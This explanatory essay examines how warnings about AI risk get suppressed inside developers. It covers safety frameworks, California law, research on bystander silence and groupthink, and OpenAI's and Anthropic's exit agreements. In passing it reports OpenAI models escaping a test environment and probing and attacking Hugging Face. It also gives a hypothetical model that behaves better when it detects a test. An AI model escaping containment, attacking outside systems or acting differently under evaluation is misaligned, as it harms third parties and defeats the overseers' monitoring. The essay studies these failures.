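# Suppression of warnings about AI risks in companies and public debate

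## What counts as suppressing a warning about AI?

In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the months before, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives set the concerns aside to meet release deadlines, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). In the copy of the article that DT Next published, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

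A warning is a statement, to someone who could act on it, that a system or plan may cause serious harm. Suppression is anything, other than an answer on the merits, that stops people from voicing, understanding, passing on or considering a warning. It can be unintentional. A director who threatens an engineer into silence suppresses a warning, and so does a manager who leaves it unread until after the launch. The two differ in blame, and the law often treats them differently, but the definition covers both because in each case the people who approved the launch didn't know what the engineer knew.

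### How a model gets from training to release

Most people in a position to give such warnings work for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 calculations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

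The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, gives a standard account of how these companies build a model. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they feed the data to the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and they alternate this work with tests until the model meets their specifications. They then add other components, such as content filters and a chat interface, to make a usable system. They deploy the system internally, for their own staff, or externally, for customers or the public, and then monitor and update it. In practice, these stages overlap.

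The company developing a model normally decides when it moves to the next phase. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three phases (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model enters the next one. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. An employee with a worry therefore has to persuade people who are also responsible for the release schedule, either directly or through someone else.

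OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is an example of a company safety framework, a document in which a developer describes how it plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. Such frameworks usually set thresholds, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place during development. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time because the model, if suitably equipped,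 could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

The companies write these rules and change them. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the legal requirements of California and the European Union.

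A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Large frontier developers in California must by law publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators, and they may use the system card to do so. They must publish this information by the time they deploy the model, so outsiders may first read about a danger on the day the product comes out.

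The public sees even less about internal use. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes use by a company's own staff. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, but these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The July attack began during a test, before the question of a system card came up. At that stage, nearly everyone who could give a warning was a company employee.

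### The five steps a warning must pass

A warning affects a decision only if five things happen in turn. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of warnings make it through each step.

| Step | What has to happen | Left from 100 dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees the danger | 80 |
| Speaking | That person decides to raise it | 64 |
| Wording | The listener understands what it is and how serious | 51 |
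| Reaching | The warning gets to someone with authority to act | 41 |
| Timing | It gets there before the point of commitment | 33 |

The last figure is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. About two thirds of the dangers never reach a decision-maker in time, although no single step looks badly broken. The 80% is invented, and real rates will differ between steps and between companies.

Because the chances multiply, a company that fully fixes one step, for example with a reporting line so safe that everyone who sees a danger uses it, raises the overall chance that a warning arrives in time only from 33% to 41%. Additional witnesses help more, up to a point. If two employees notice the same danger independently and their warnings travel by separate routes, the chance that at least one arrives in time is 1 − 0.67², or about 55%. But colleagues tend to report to the same managers. If the reaching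 and timing steps depend on one shared manager, who lets every warning through in 64% of cases and none in the rest, two employees have a 49% chance, and even a hundred employees cannot get above 64%.

Noticing a danger depends on access and on instruments. The two OpenAI employees were complaining about this step, since a company that does not monitor its models will have fewer dangers to report. If nobody sees a danger, there is no warning to suppress, even if negligence is the reason nobody saw it. Press accounts often do not distinguish between failing to notice a warning sign and failing to act on it. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Only a failure to act can involve suppression, because somebody must first have seen the sign.

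A warning can also fail to reach the people who could act on it, even after someone has voiced it clearly. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, told reporters in an article carried by DT Next that his team had found a flaw exposing a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The team submitted a report through OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme, where it languished. It reached the right engineers only after Wardle wrote directly to friends at the company and to its head of information security, who all responded. A report from someone without those contacts might have gone unanswered for longer.

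Timing depends on the point of commitment, the moment after which stopping or reversing a launch, training run or contract becomes much harder or more expensive. A single model has several such points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that assembling the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so acting on a doubt about the training run costs least before the run begins. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, with some expense and embarrassment, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work) it has released for anyone to download. When the testing itself is dangerous, as it was in July, the deadline is the start of the test.

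Self-censorship means withholding or weakening a view one holds because of the expected reaction. The person may say nothing, or say less than they believe. A euphemism is a milder expression used in place of a plainer one, which makes what it describes seem less serious. For example, an engineer who thinks that a model may break into other companies' computers might write that it "shows some boundary-testing behaviour", which managers can pass up the hierarchy without alarming anyone. Not every euphemism is self-censorship, since people also pick up their company's vocabulary without thinking about it.

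Audience pressure is the effect on speakers of what they expect colleagues, managers, investors, politicians or the public to reward or punish. Self-censorship is one of its results. Audience pressure can affect whether people give a warning, how they word it, and whether it reaches those higher up, because a middle manager deciding whether to pass it on also has an audience. It can also make a warning come too late. For example, an employee who spends three weeks looking for a safe way to raise a concern may raise it after the launch.

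### Rejected, secret and mistaken warnings

A warning that leaders considered and rejected has not been suppressed. OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a rejection addresses the merits if the leaders understood the danger and gave a relevant reason, such as that the test result was an artefact or that an existing safeguard already covers the case. Deadlines make this hard to judge. Leaders who weigh a small risk against an expensive delay have considered the warning, even if they weigh badly, but those who reply only with the date have not. In the exchange that DT Next published, the executives told the two employees that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. That reply seems to address only the schedule, though the email may not include everything the executives considered.

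Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a server would help the next attacker, and California lets developers black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Whether secrecy suppresses a warning depends on who lacks the information. OpenAI fixed the flaw that Wardle's team had found and acknowledged it in its release notes without giving details, but by then the people who could fix it knew everything they needed. If the details had been kept from those people, the secrecy would have stopped the warning. Trade secret claims need the most scrutiny, because a developer has commercial reasons to keep information private whether or not it concerns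 a danger.

Whether a warning was right is separate from how people treated it. A company can suppress a mistaken warning by punishing the employee before anyone has checked the claim. It can also fairly reject a warning that later proves correct, if the evidence at the time was weak. A later accident, or the lack of one, therefore does not show whether the company suppressed a warning.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

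Outsiders can study only the warnings that eventually became public. When an employee raises a problem and a manager fixes it the same week, usually nobody writes about it, so the known cases make companies look less responsive than they are. The known cases also leave out employees who say nothing or sign an agreement not to talk, which makes companies look more open than they are. Published cases alone cannot show which group of missing cases is larger, but confidential surveys and similar methods can recover some of them.

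Legal restraints also make the surviving cases hard to interpret. In June 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it) published an open letter, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found little substance in their specific charges. The one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The whistleblowers wrote that agreements staff had signed as a condition of their jobs forbade them to say more. OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous terms. The whistleblowers' explanation may well have been true, but readers outside the company could not tell whether they were barred from saying more or had nothing more to say.

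Accidents distort the picture further, because people go looking for the warnings that preceded them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* then cited five people familiar with the matter, who described internal complaints about lax security dating back to before late 2022. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its programme is working. The complaints may have been sound, but reporters do not search in the same way for warnings about dangers that never materialised, so the public seldom hears about those warnings.

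Suppose that staff send a company's leaders 100 warnings in a year, and five of them describe something that later goes wrong. (These numbers are invented too.) A journalist who investigates after the accidents finds only the five correct warnings, but the leaders received all 100 with nothing to show which five would prove correct. This does not excuse them for ignoring the warnings, since a one-in-twenty chance of a grave accident can justify a delay. But "they were told" is a weaker charge than it sounds until we know what else they were told and how specific the message was.

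The Hugging Face attack has already produced judgements of this sort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher found traces of OpenAI's models probing the site as early as 13 May, and that an outside expert called the activity a "clear warning sign". The expert made her assessment after the July attack, when she knew what to look for. OpenAI also appealed to hindsight. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* quotes the company's report as saying that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." That phrase suits a company under criticism because it suggests that the signals became clear only afterwards, but according to the report's own timeline, an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were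 reaching the open internet.

Dated documents are the best protection against hindsight. An email from before the accident that names the danger, together with the reply its author received, shows what people knew and how they weighed it. The two employees' messages are evidence of that kind, at least for the reporters who saw them. Former employees' recollections of having worried, gathered after the damage was public, deserve less weight, even if they are honest.

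## Why do people who see a danger stay silent?

Employees who notice a danger and say nothing leave no written record of it. Psychologists have therefore studied silence mostly through laboratory experiments, where they know what each person saw, and by asking employees in confidence what they had not said. Nearly all of this research predates modern AI, and most of its subjects were students and office workers.

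### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley described the best-known of these experiments in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then piped in white smoke through a vent. Hidden observers timed how long it took anyone to leave and report the smoke, and ended the experiment after six minutes. Some students sat alone, some sat with two other participants, and some sat with two actors told to stay calm and keep writing.

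| Who was in the room | How many reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students | 38% of groups (3 of 8) |
| One student and two calm actors | 10% of students |

The other five groups never reported the smoke, even after it had filled the room, according to a psychology textbook on the website of CNM, a college in New Mexico. If each of three students had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

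Smoke from a vent might mean a fire or a faulty radiator. An unsure student keeps a calm face while glancing at the two others in the room to see how they are reacting. The others are doing the same, so each student sees two people who seem unworried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group privately hold a view but each believes the others do not.

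The students' accounts complicate this explanation. In the interviews that Grace (2021) quotes from the original paper, those who had stayed in the room said they had decided it was not a fire. They thought it was steam, or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. If they were telling the truth, pluralistic ignorance describes the first minute better than the sixth, because by the end they were no longer worried. A company that surveys its engineers after a bad launch might likewise find few who remember being alarmed.

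People also noticed the smoke more slowly in groups. A student alone typically saw it within five seconds, but in groups the first person to see it typically took 20 seconds. The researchers thought that people keep their eyes on their own work when others are around so that they don't seem to be staring.

Darley and Latané tested another explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness assumes that somebody else will act. They put each student in a separate room to talk with others over an intercom, then played a recording that sounded like one of the others having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who believed that they alone could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening.

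Even when each person in a group is less likely to act, the chance that at least one of them will act can be just as high. If five real listeners each had a 31% chance of helping, at least one would help 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), almost the same rate as for one listener alone. In the smoke room, where people could watch each other, groups of three were much less likely to act than one person alone. Seeing calm colleagues may therefore do more harm than assuming that someone else is handling the problem, although the samples were too small to settle it. Both effects can arise in an internal chat channel where 200 engineers can see the same odd test result and nobody remarks on it, because each engineer can assume that someone else is handling it and can see that no one else seems concerned.

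Later research supports the bystander effect but also shows its limits. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a summary for teachers and researchers, reports a 1981 review in which people helped more often when alone than when with others in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, and under 53% did when with others. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled data from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise faster. Philpot (2020) examined surveillance footage of real public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. A street fight is easy to recognise, but a strange result in a model's test log is more like the smoke, since it could be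 a sign of serious danger or a bug in the test.

### Does AI need a fire alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the smoke-room experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to explain why people put off work on the dangers of AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He thinks that people in the smoke room believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really afraid of looking foolish. His evidence is that people leave when an alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is a better sign of fire. On his account, an alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

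Yudkowsky argued that no development short of AGI itself would do the same for AI, because people could dispute every sign. When a program beats the world's best players at Go, a sceptic can reply that Go turned out to be easier than people thought. Leading researchers had said that they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with their current tools, or once their own work stopped feeling difficult. Yudkowsky replied that by then it would be too late to prepare. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky suggested that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everybody else shared their estimate of the danger and agreed on what to do about it. If acting now would then feel very different to them, they had been uncertain about other people.

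One piece of Yudkowsky's evidence is weaker than he suggests. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could take over all occupations within 121 years. For researchers who were asked instead when machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it was a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were giving socially acceptable answers instead of forecasts. But commenters on his essay pointed out that the first group had already estimated when several specific occupations could be automated, and may have given a later date for all occupations to stay consistent with those answers.

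Katja Grace, who ran that survey with colleagues, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* that she doubted fire alarms work as he described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Grace argued that when alarms do work, they mostly wake people who are asleep or signal that an authority wants people to leave. They also let nervous people cite a reason for concern other than their own fear.

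Grace argued that people usually respond to danger gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person goes to look, and the level of concern rises or falls with each exchange. A small number of scientists worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976. Bans on the chemicals responsible followed, without everyone agreeing at any single moment. Grace therefore rejected the idea that people must either act before they are convinced or wait forever. She advised them to keep weighing the evidence and to correct for the pressure to seem relaxed.

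Grace also questioned whether fear of looking frightened explains the experiment. People find it just as hard to correct a professor's equation in front of a class or wear a cape in public, though neither suggests cowardice. One of her alternatives is that leaving a room implicitly invites others to follow, and people dread having that invitation ignored. Someone who announces "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" on the way out admits to fear but withdraws the invitation. That should make leaving harder if people are afraid of looking frightened, and easier if they are afraid of being ignored. Nobody seems to have tested this. Grace also pointed out that there was no fire, so the groups that stayed put were right and the lone students may have overreacted.

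Yudkowsky and Grace agree that people are less cautious around others than they would be alone. They disagree about whether this pressure eases before it is too late, though Grace conceded that she suspected it would not in the case of AI. Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view is more plausible inside a company, where there is less time. Concern about the ozone layer had years to build, but a team that notices something odd a week before a launch has only a few meetings. Grace's best suggestion for that situation is to write the rule before anyone is nervous, because someone who drafts a cautious policy months ahead does not look frightened. The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks could work this way, as long as companies do not rewrite them when a model gets close to reaching them.

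### What a single ally does

Nobody in the smoke room knew the right answer, but Solomon Asch tested what people do when they can see that the group is wrong. In the early 1950s he seated one student among several actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On most rounds the actors all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. People who answered alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, according to Macmillan's *Social Influence*, a textbook chapter. When the actors gave a wrong answer, students went along with it more than a third of the time.

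Most answers in Asch's experiments were still correct, which summaries of his work often leave out. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes a variation that is more useful to someone deciding whether to speak. When Asch told one actor to give the right answer, students' errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. Even when one actor gave an answer that was further off than the majority's, the students made errors only 9% of the time. Much of the pressure had come from unanimity, so any open disagreement reduced it.

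Asch also tried taking the ally away. When the ally joined the majority halfway through, students soon conformed about as often as those who had never had one. When he left the room for an appointment, conformity rose less. By analogy, a safety researcher who resigns may leave colleagues freer to object than one who stays and publicly adopts the company's view. The comparison is loose, because Asch's students were judging lines among strangers and had nothing at stake.

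Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Asch's conformity experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33% (*The Power of Social Influence*, 2023). When they paid students for correct answers, the rate fell to 25%, a smaller drop than Asch found when one other person in the group answered correctly. Each person who speaks up also makes it easier for the next, so some theorists expect silence to break suddenly.

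People who conform have reason to fear being punished for dissent. Chekroun and Brauer (2002) summarise older experiments in which groups disliked members who deviated, ignored their views, gave them the unpleasant tasks and tried to exclude them. Someone who expects to lose influence by objecting may be right, and may sensibly stay silent to save that influence for a more important issue, but they can keep doing this indefinitely.

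### Bad news for the boss

People in a hierarchy also have to consider how a warning will make them look to their superiors. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students take a phone message telling another participant to call home about very good or very bad news. Students were more likely to pass on the full message when the news was good. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had people tell others how they had done on a test. People hesitated over a bad result only when the recipient could see them, which suggests that they were more concerned with how they looked than with sparing their own feelings.

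Neither experiment involved a boss, and the students had not caused the bad news. An engineer who reports that a model has failed a safety test is telling someone who decides on promotions about a failure that may reflect on the engineer's own team. The MUM effect is probably stronger in that situation, though these studies cannot show by how much.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 volunteers from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Many also thought that speaking up would make no difference, and both reasons came up more often than fear of punishment. The sample was small, and the issues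 were mostly ordinary ones such as a colleague's competence or a badly run process. People may be more willing to report a danger to the public than to criticize a manager, although warning about a launch often involves criticizing a manager.

Many employees have never tested whether their boss would punish them. James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), found that people carry unwritten rules about speaking to superiors from job to job and apply them without checking. They identified five:

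- Criticising a procedure insults the person who designed it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly said less, even after the researchers allowed for personality and for how open the boss was.

Each rule is reasonable some of the time, but together they make it hard to warn about a new kind of danger. Evidence is thin at first, so the demand for solid data delays the warning. The rules also keep employees from raising it at the launch meeting, which is too public, or with their manager's manager. They can only speak privately to their own manager, who is responsible for the schedule and may have designed the test. Even if that manager is friendly, employees who learned the rules under a different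 one may still stay silent.

Edmondson calls the opposite condition psychological safety, a shared belief among team members that it is safe to take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that scored higher on psychological safety did more to learn from their errors, and observers rated their performance higher. The study measured teams at only one point in time, so it cannot rule out that teams feel safe because they succeed.

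An earlier study of hers shows how easily outsiders can misread silence. She expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer medication errors, but they recorded more. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report their errors. A frontier developer that logs 50 internal safety concerns a year could therefore be in better shape than one that logs five.

### Facts that nobody puts together

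A group can also miss a danger when nobody is afraid to speak, because no single member knows enough to recognise it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was best on the full set of facts. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did, although the group together still had all the facts. Psychologists call this distribution of facts a hidden profile.

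In a simplified example, three managers are deciding whether to launch a model. Between them they know five relevant facts, all equally important.

| Fact | Who knows it | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| The model beats its predecessor on every benchmark | All three | Launch |
| A rival will release a similar model next week | All three | Launch |
| The model behaves better when it can tell that it is in a test | Head of testing | Delay |
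| Monitoring covers only half of the company's servers | Head of security | Delay |
| The first big customer will connect the model to live payments | Head of sales | Delay |

Each manager knows the same two reasons to launch and one reason to wait that the others don't know, so all three vote to launch. Together, they know three reasons to wait and two to launch. Counting these reasons equally understates the danger, because the three risks make each other worse. A model that behaves worse outside tests is more dangerous if half the servers are unwatched and the model can access customers' money. The head of sales may not think of the payments deal as a safety matter.

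Facts that everyone in a group knows are more likely to come up in discussion than facts that only one person knows. In the model that Stasser and Titus used, each person who knows a fact mentions it with some probability *p*, so a fact known to *n* people comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a group of three, if *p* is 40%, each shared fact has a 78% chance of being mentioned and each private fact has a 40% chance. If there are three private facts, all of them come up only 6% of the time (0.4³). If an impatient chief executive halves *p* to 20%, that figure drops below 1%. Self-censorship by each person can therefore make the group very unlikely to see the whole danger.

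Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering more than 3,000 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the facts. These experiments do not show how common the problem is, because the researchers arranged for the shared facts to point to the wrong answer, whereas in many real decisions they point to the right one.

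### Groupthink and its critics

Irving Janis tried to explain several of these failures with one theory. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he studied American foreign-policy disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and argued that close-knit groups can come to value agreement more than a realistic look at the alternatives. In his theory the main cause is cohesion, which becomes dangerous when the group is also cut off from outside advice, has a leader who pushes a favourite option, or is under heavy stress. The symptoms include self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards", members who shield the leader from unwelcome information. Chekroun and Brauer note that, in Janis's account, such groups brutally brought dissenters into line or cut them "out of the loop".

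Experiments have given little support to the full theory of groupthink, though many people now use the word for any bad decision by a group that got on well. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Matie Flowers varied the cohesion of small groups and the style of their leaders. Groups whose leaders invited other views brought up more facts and more solutions, and cohesion made no clear difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues reached a similar result in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), where they coded historians' accounts of real government decisions. Faulty procedures and structure predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not.

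Janis also chose his main cases knowing they had ended badly, which invites the same hindsight as searching for warnings after an accident. In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), Robert Baron argued that the symptoms are real but occur in many kinds of ordinary groups, without the special conditions Janis thought necessary. If he is right, a close-knit safety team is no cause for alarm, and the signs to look for are a leader who states a preference before others have spoken and a lack of outside advice.

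### How far this applies to AI companies

Direct evidence from AI organisations is scarce. The Institute for Classical Dialogue has invited junior staff at AI safety and evaluation organisations to take a four-minute survey on whether they hold back in front of senior colleagues. The institute says in its invitation that rank is the strongest predictor of silence and that open-door messages do little to change this, but both claims come from research on other workplaces. Telling respondents the expected answer beforehand may also bias the results. Most of the organisations it names, such as METR and Redwood, study AI risk from outside the frontier developers.

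People at frontier developers probably have less reason to fear dismissal than the subjects of the older studies, because they are well paid and many could find another job quickly. But the employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed worried more about harming their reputation or speaking up in vain than about punishment, and a high salary removes neither worry. Being able to change jobs easily can also reduce the number of warnings. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave a failing organisation have less reason to stay and complain. If the most worried researchers move to a rival or a non-profit, fewer people who might object will be at the next launch meeting.

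Many of these companies also employ people to look for dangers. This is probably the biggest difference from the smoke room, where reporting the smoke was nobody's job. A safety researcher who raises a concern is doing what the company pays for, and does not have to justify making a fuss. But colleagues outside the safety team may notice a problem and assume the team already knows about it. Managers may also discount warnings from someone whose job is to produce them, much as people ignore an alarm that rings every week.

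Hidden profiles, in which relevant facts are split among the members of a group, probably apply best to AI companies, since they do not depend on fear, rank or pay. Frontier developers divide testing, security and sales among specialists, and they restrict who may see sensitive results, often for good reasons. Each restriction means that fewer staff know facts they would otherwise share. Even a company with fearless staff could therefore approve a launch that all of them would have opposed if they had known what their colleagues knew.

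## What does it cost an AI employee to speak?

An employee who publicly warns about a frontier AI developer may break a contract, lose shares worth millions of dollars and make life harder for friends who still work there. The best-documented of these risks comes from the papers OpenAI used to give departing staff.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI employees often receive most of their pay as equity (part-ownership of the company). The equity vests, or becomes theirs, while they work there, and people in the technology industry regard vested equity as money already earned. But OpenAI (2024) told departing employees in its separation letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. An executive later said this provision dated from 2019.

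By signing the release, employees gave up legal claims against OpenAI and accepted several restrictions:

- They could not make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements.
- They had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell close family, a lawyer, an accountant and a tax adviser, but were liable if any of those people told someone else.
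- If they broke these promises, they owed OpenAI for all the resulting damage, and OpenAI could take back the equity.

In return, they kept what they had already earned.

The release allowed former employees to give information to government agencies, so they could still warn a regulator. But they could not criticise OpenAI publicly, and the secrecy clause stopped them from telling others, including current staff, about the terms. Anyone who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that they had few complaints.

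OpenAI also gave people little time. In two cases that the news site Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. A representative refused one employee's request for another week, and told another, who had asked for two, that not signing "could impact your equity". When one former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company changed its threat, saying he would be ineligible for future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would have kept his equity but had no way to sell it.

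Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned in 2024. TIME put the equity he risked at about $2 million. He estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000. He explained online that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, although he did not yet know what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

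Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the exit agreements on 17 May 2024. She wrote that former employees could not even acknowledge that the agreements existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have.

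Vox then obtained company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity. Altman may have signed them without studying the details. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused him of lying to employees about how much he had known, in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025).

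On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. Vox reported that most departing employees had given in and signed.

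### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that Platformer found short on specific charges. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
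2. To give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. The fourth asked for the most, since it would let employees break confidentiality. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, explained that confidential information covers far more than trade secrets. It also includes, for example, internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed,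 but they left open who would decide whether the process had failed. An employee might think it had failed even after the company had heard the warning fairly and given reasons for rejecting it.

The signatures show that people remained cautious after OpenAI withdrew its threat. Of the seven people who gave their names, six no longer worked for the company listed beside their name. The seventh, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, presumably because they thought using their names could still harm them.

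### Anthropic's agreements

A few weeks later Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Nanda confirmed that he had signed one when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months. He had received a cash payment and had no equity to lose. He wrote that, in hindsight, he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered declining the money.

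Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a reply, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns.

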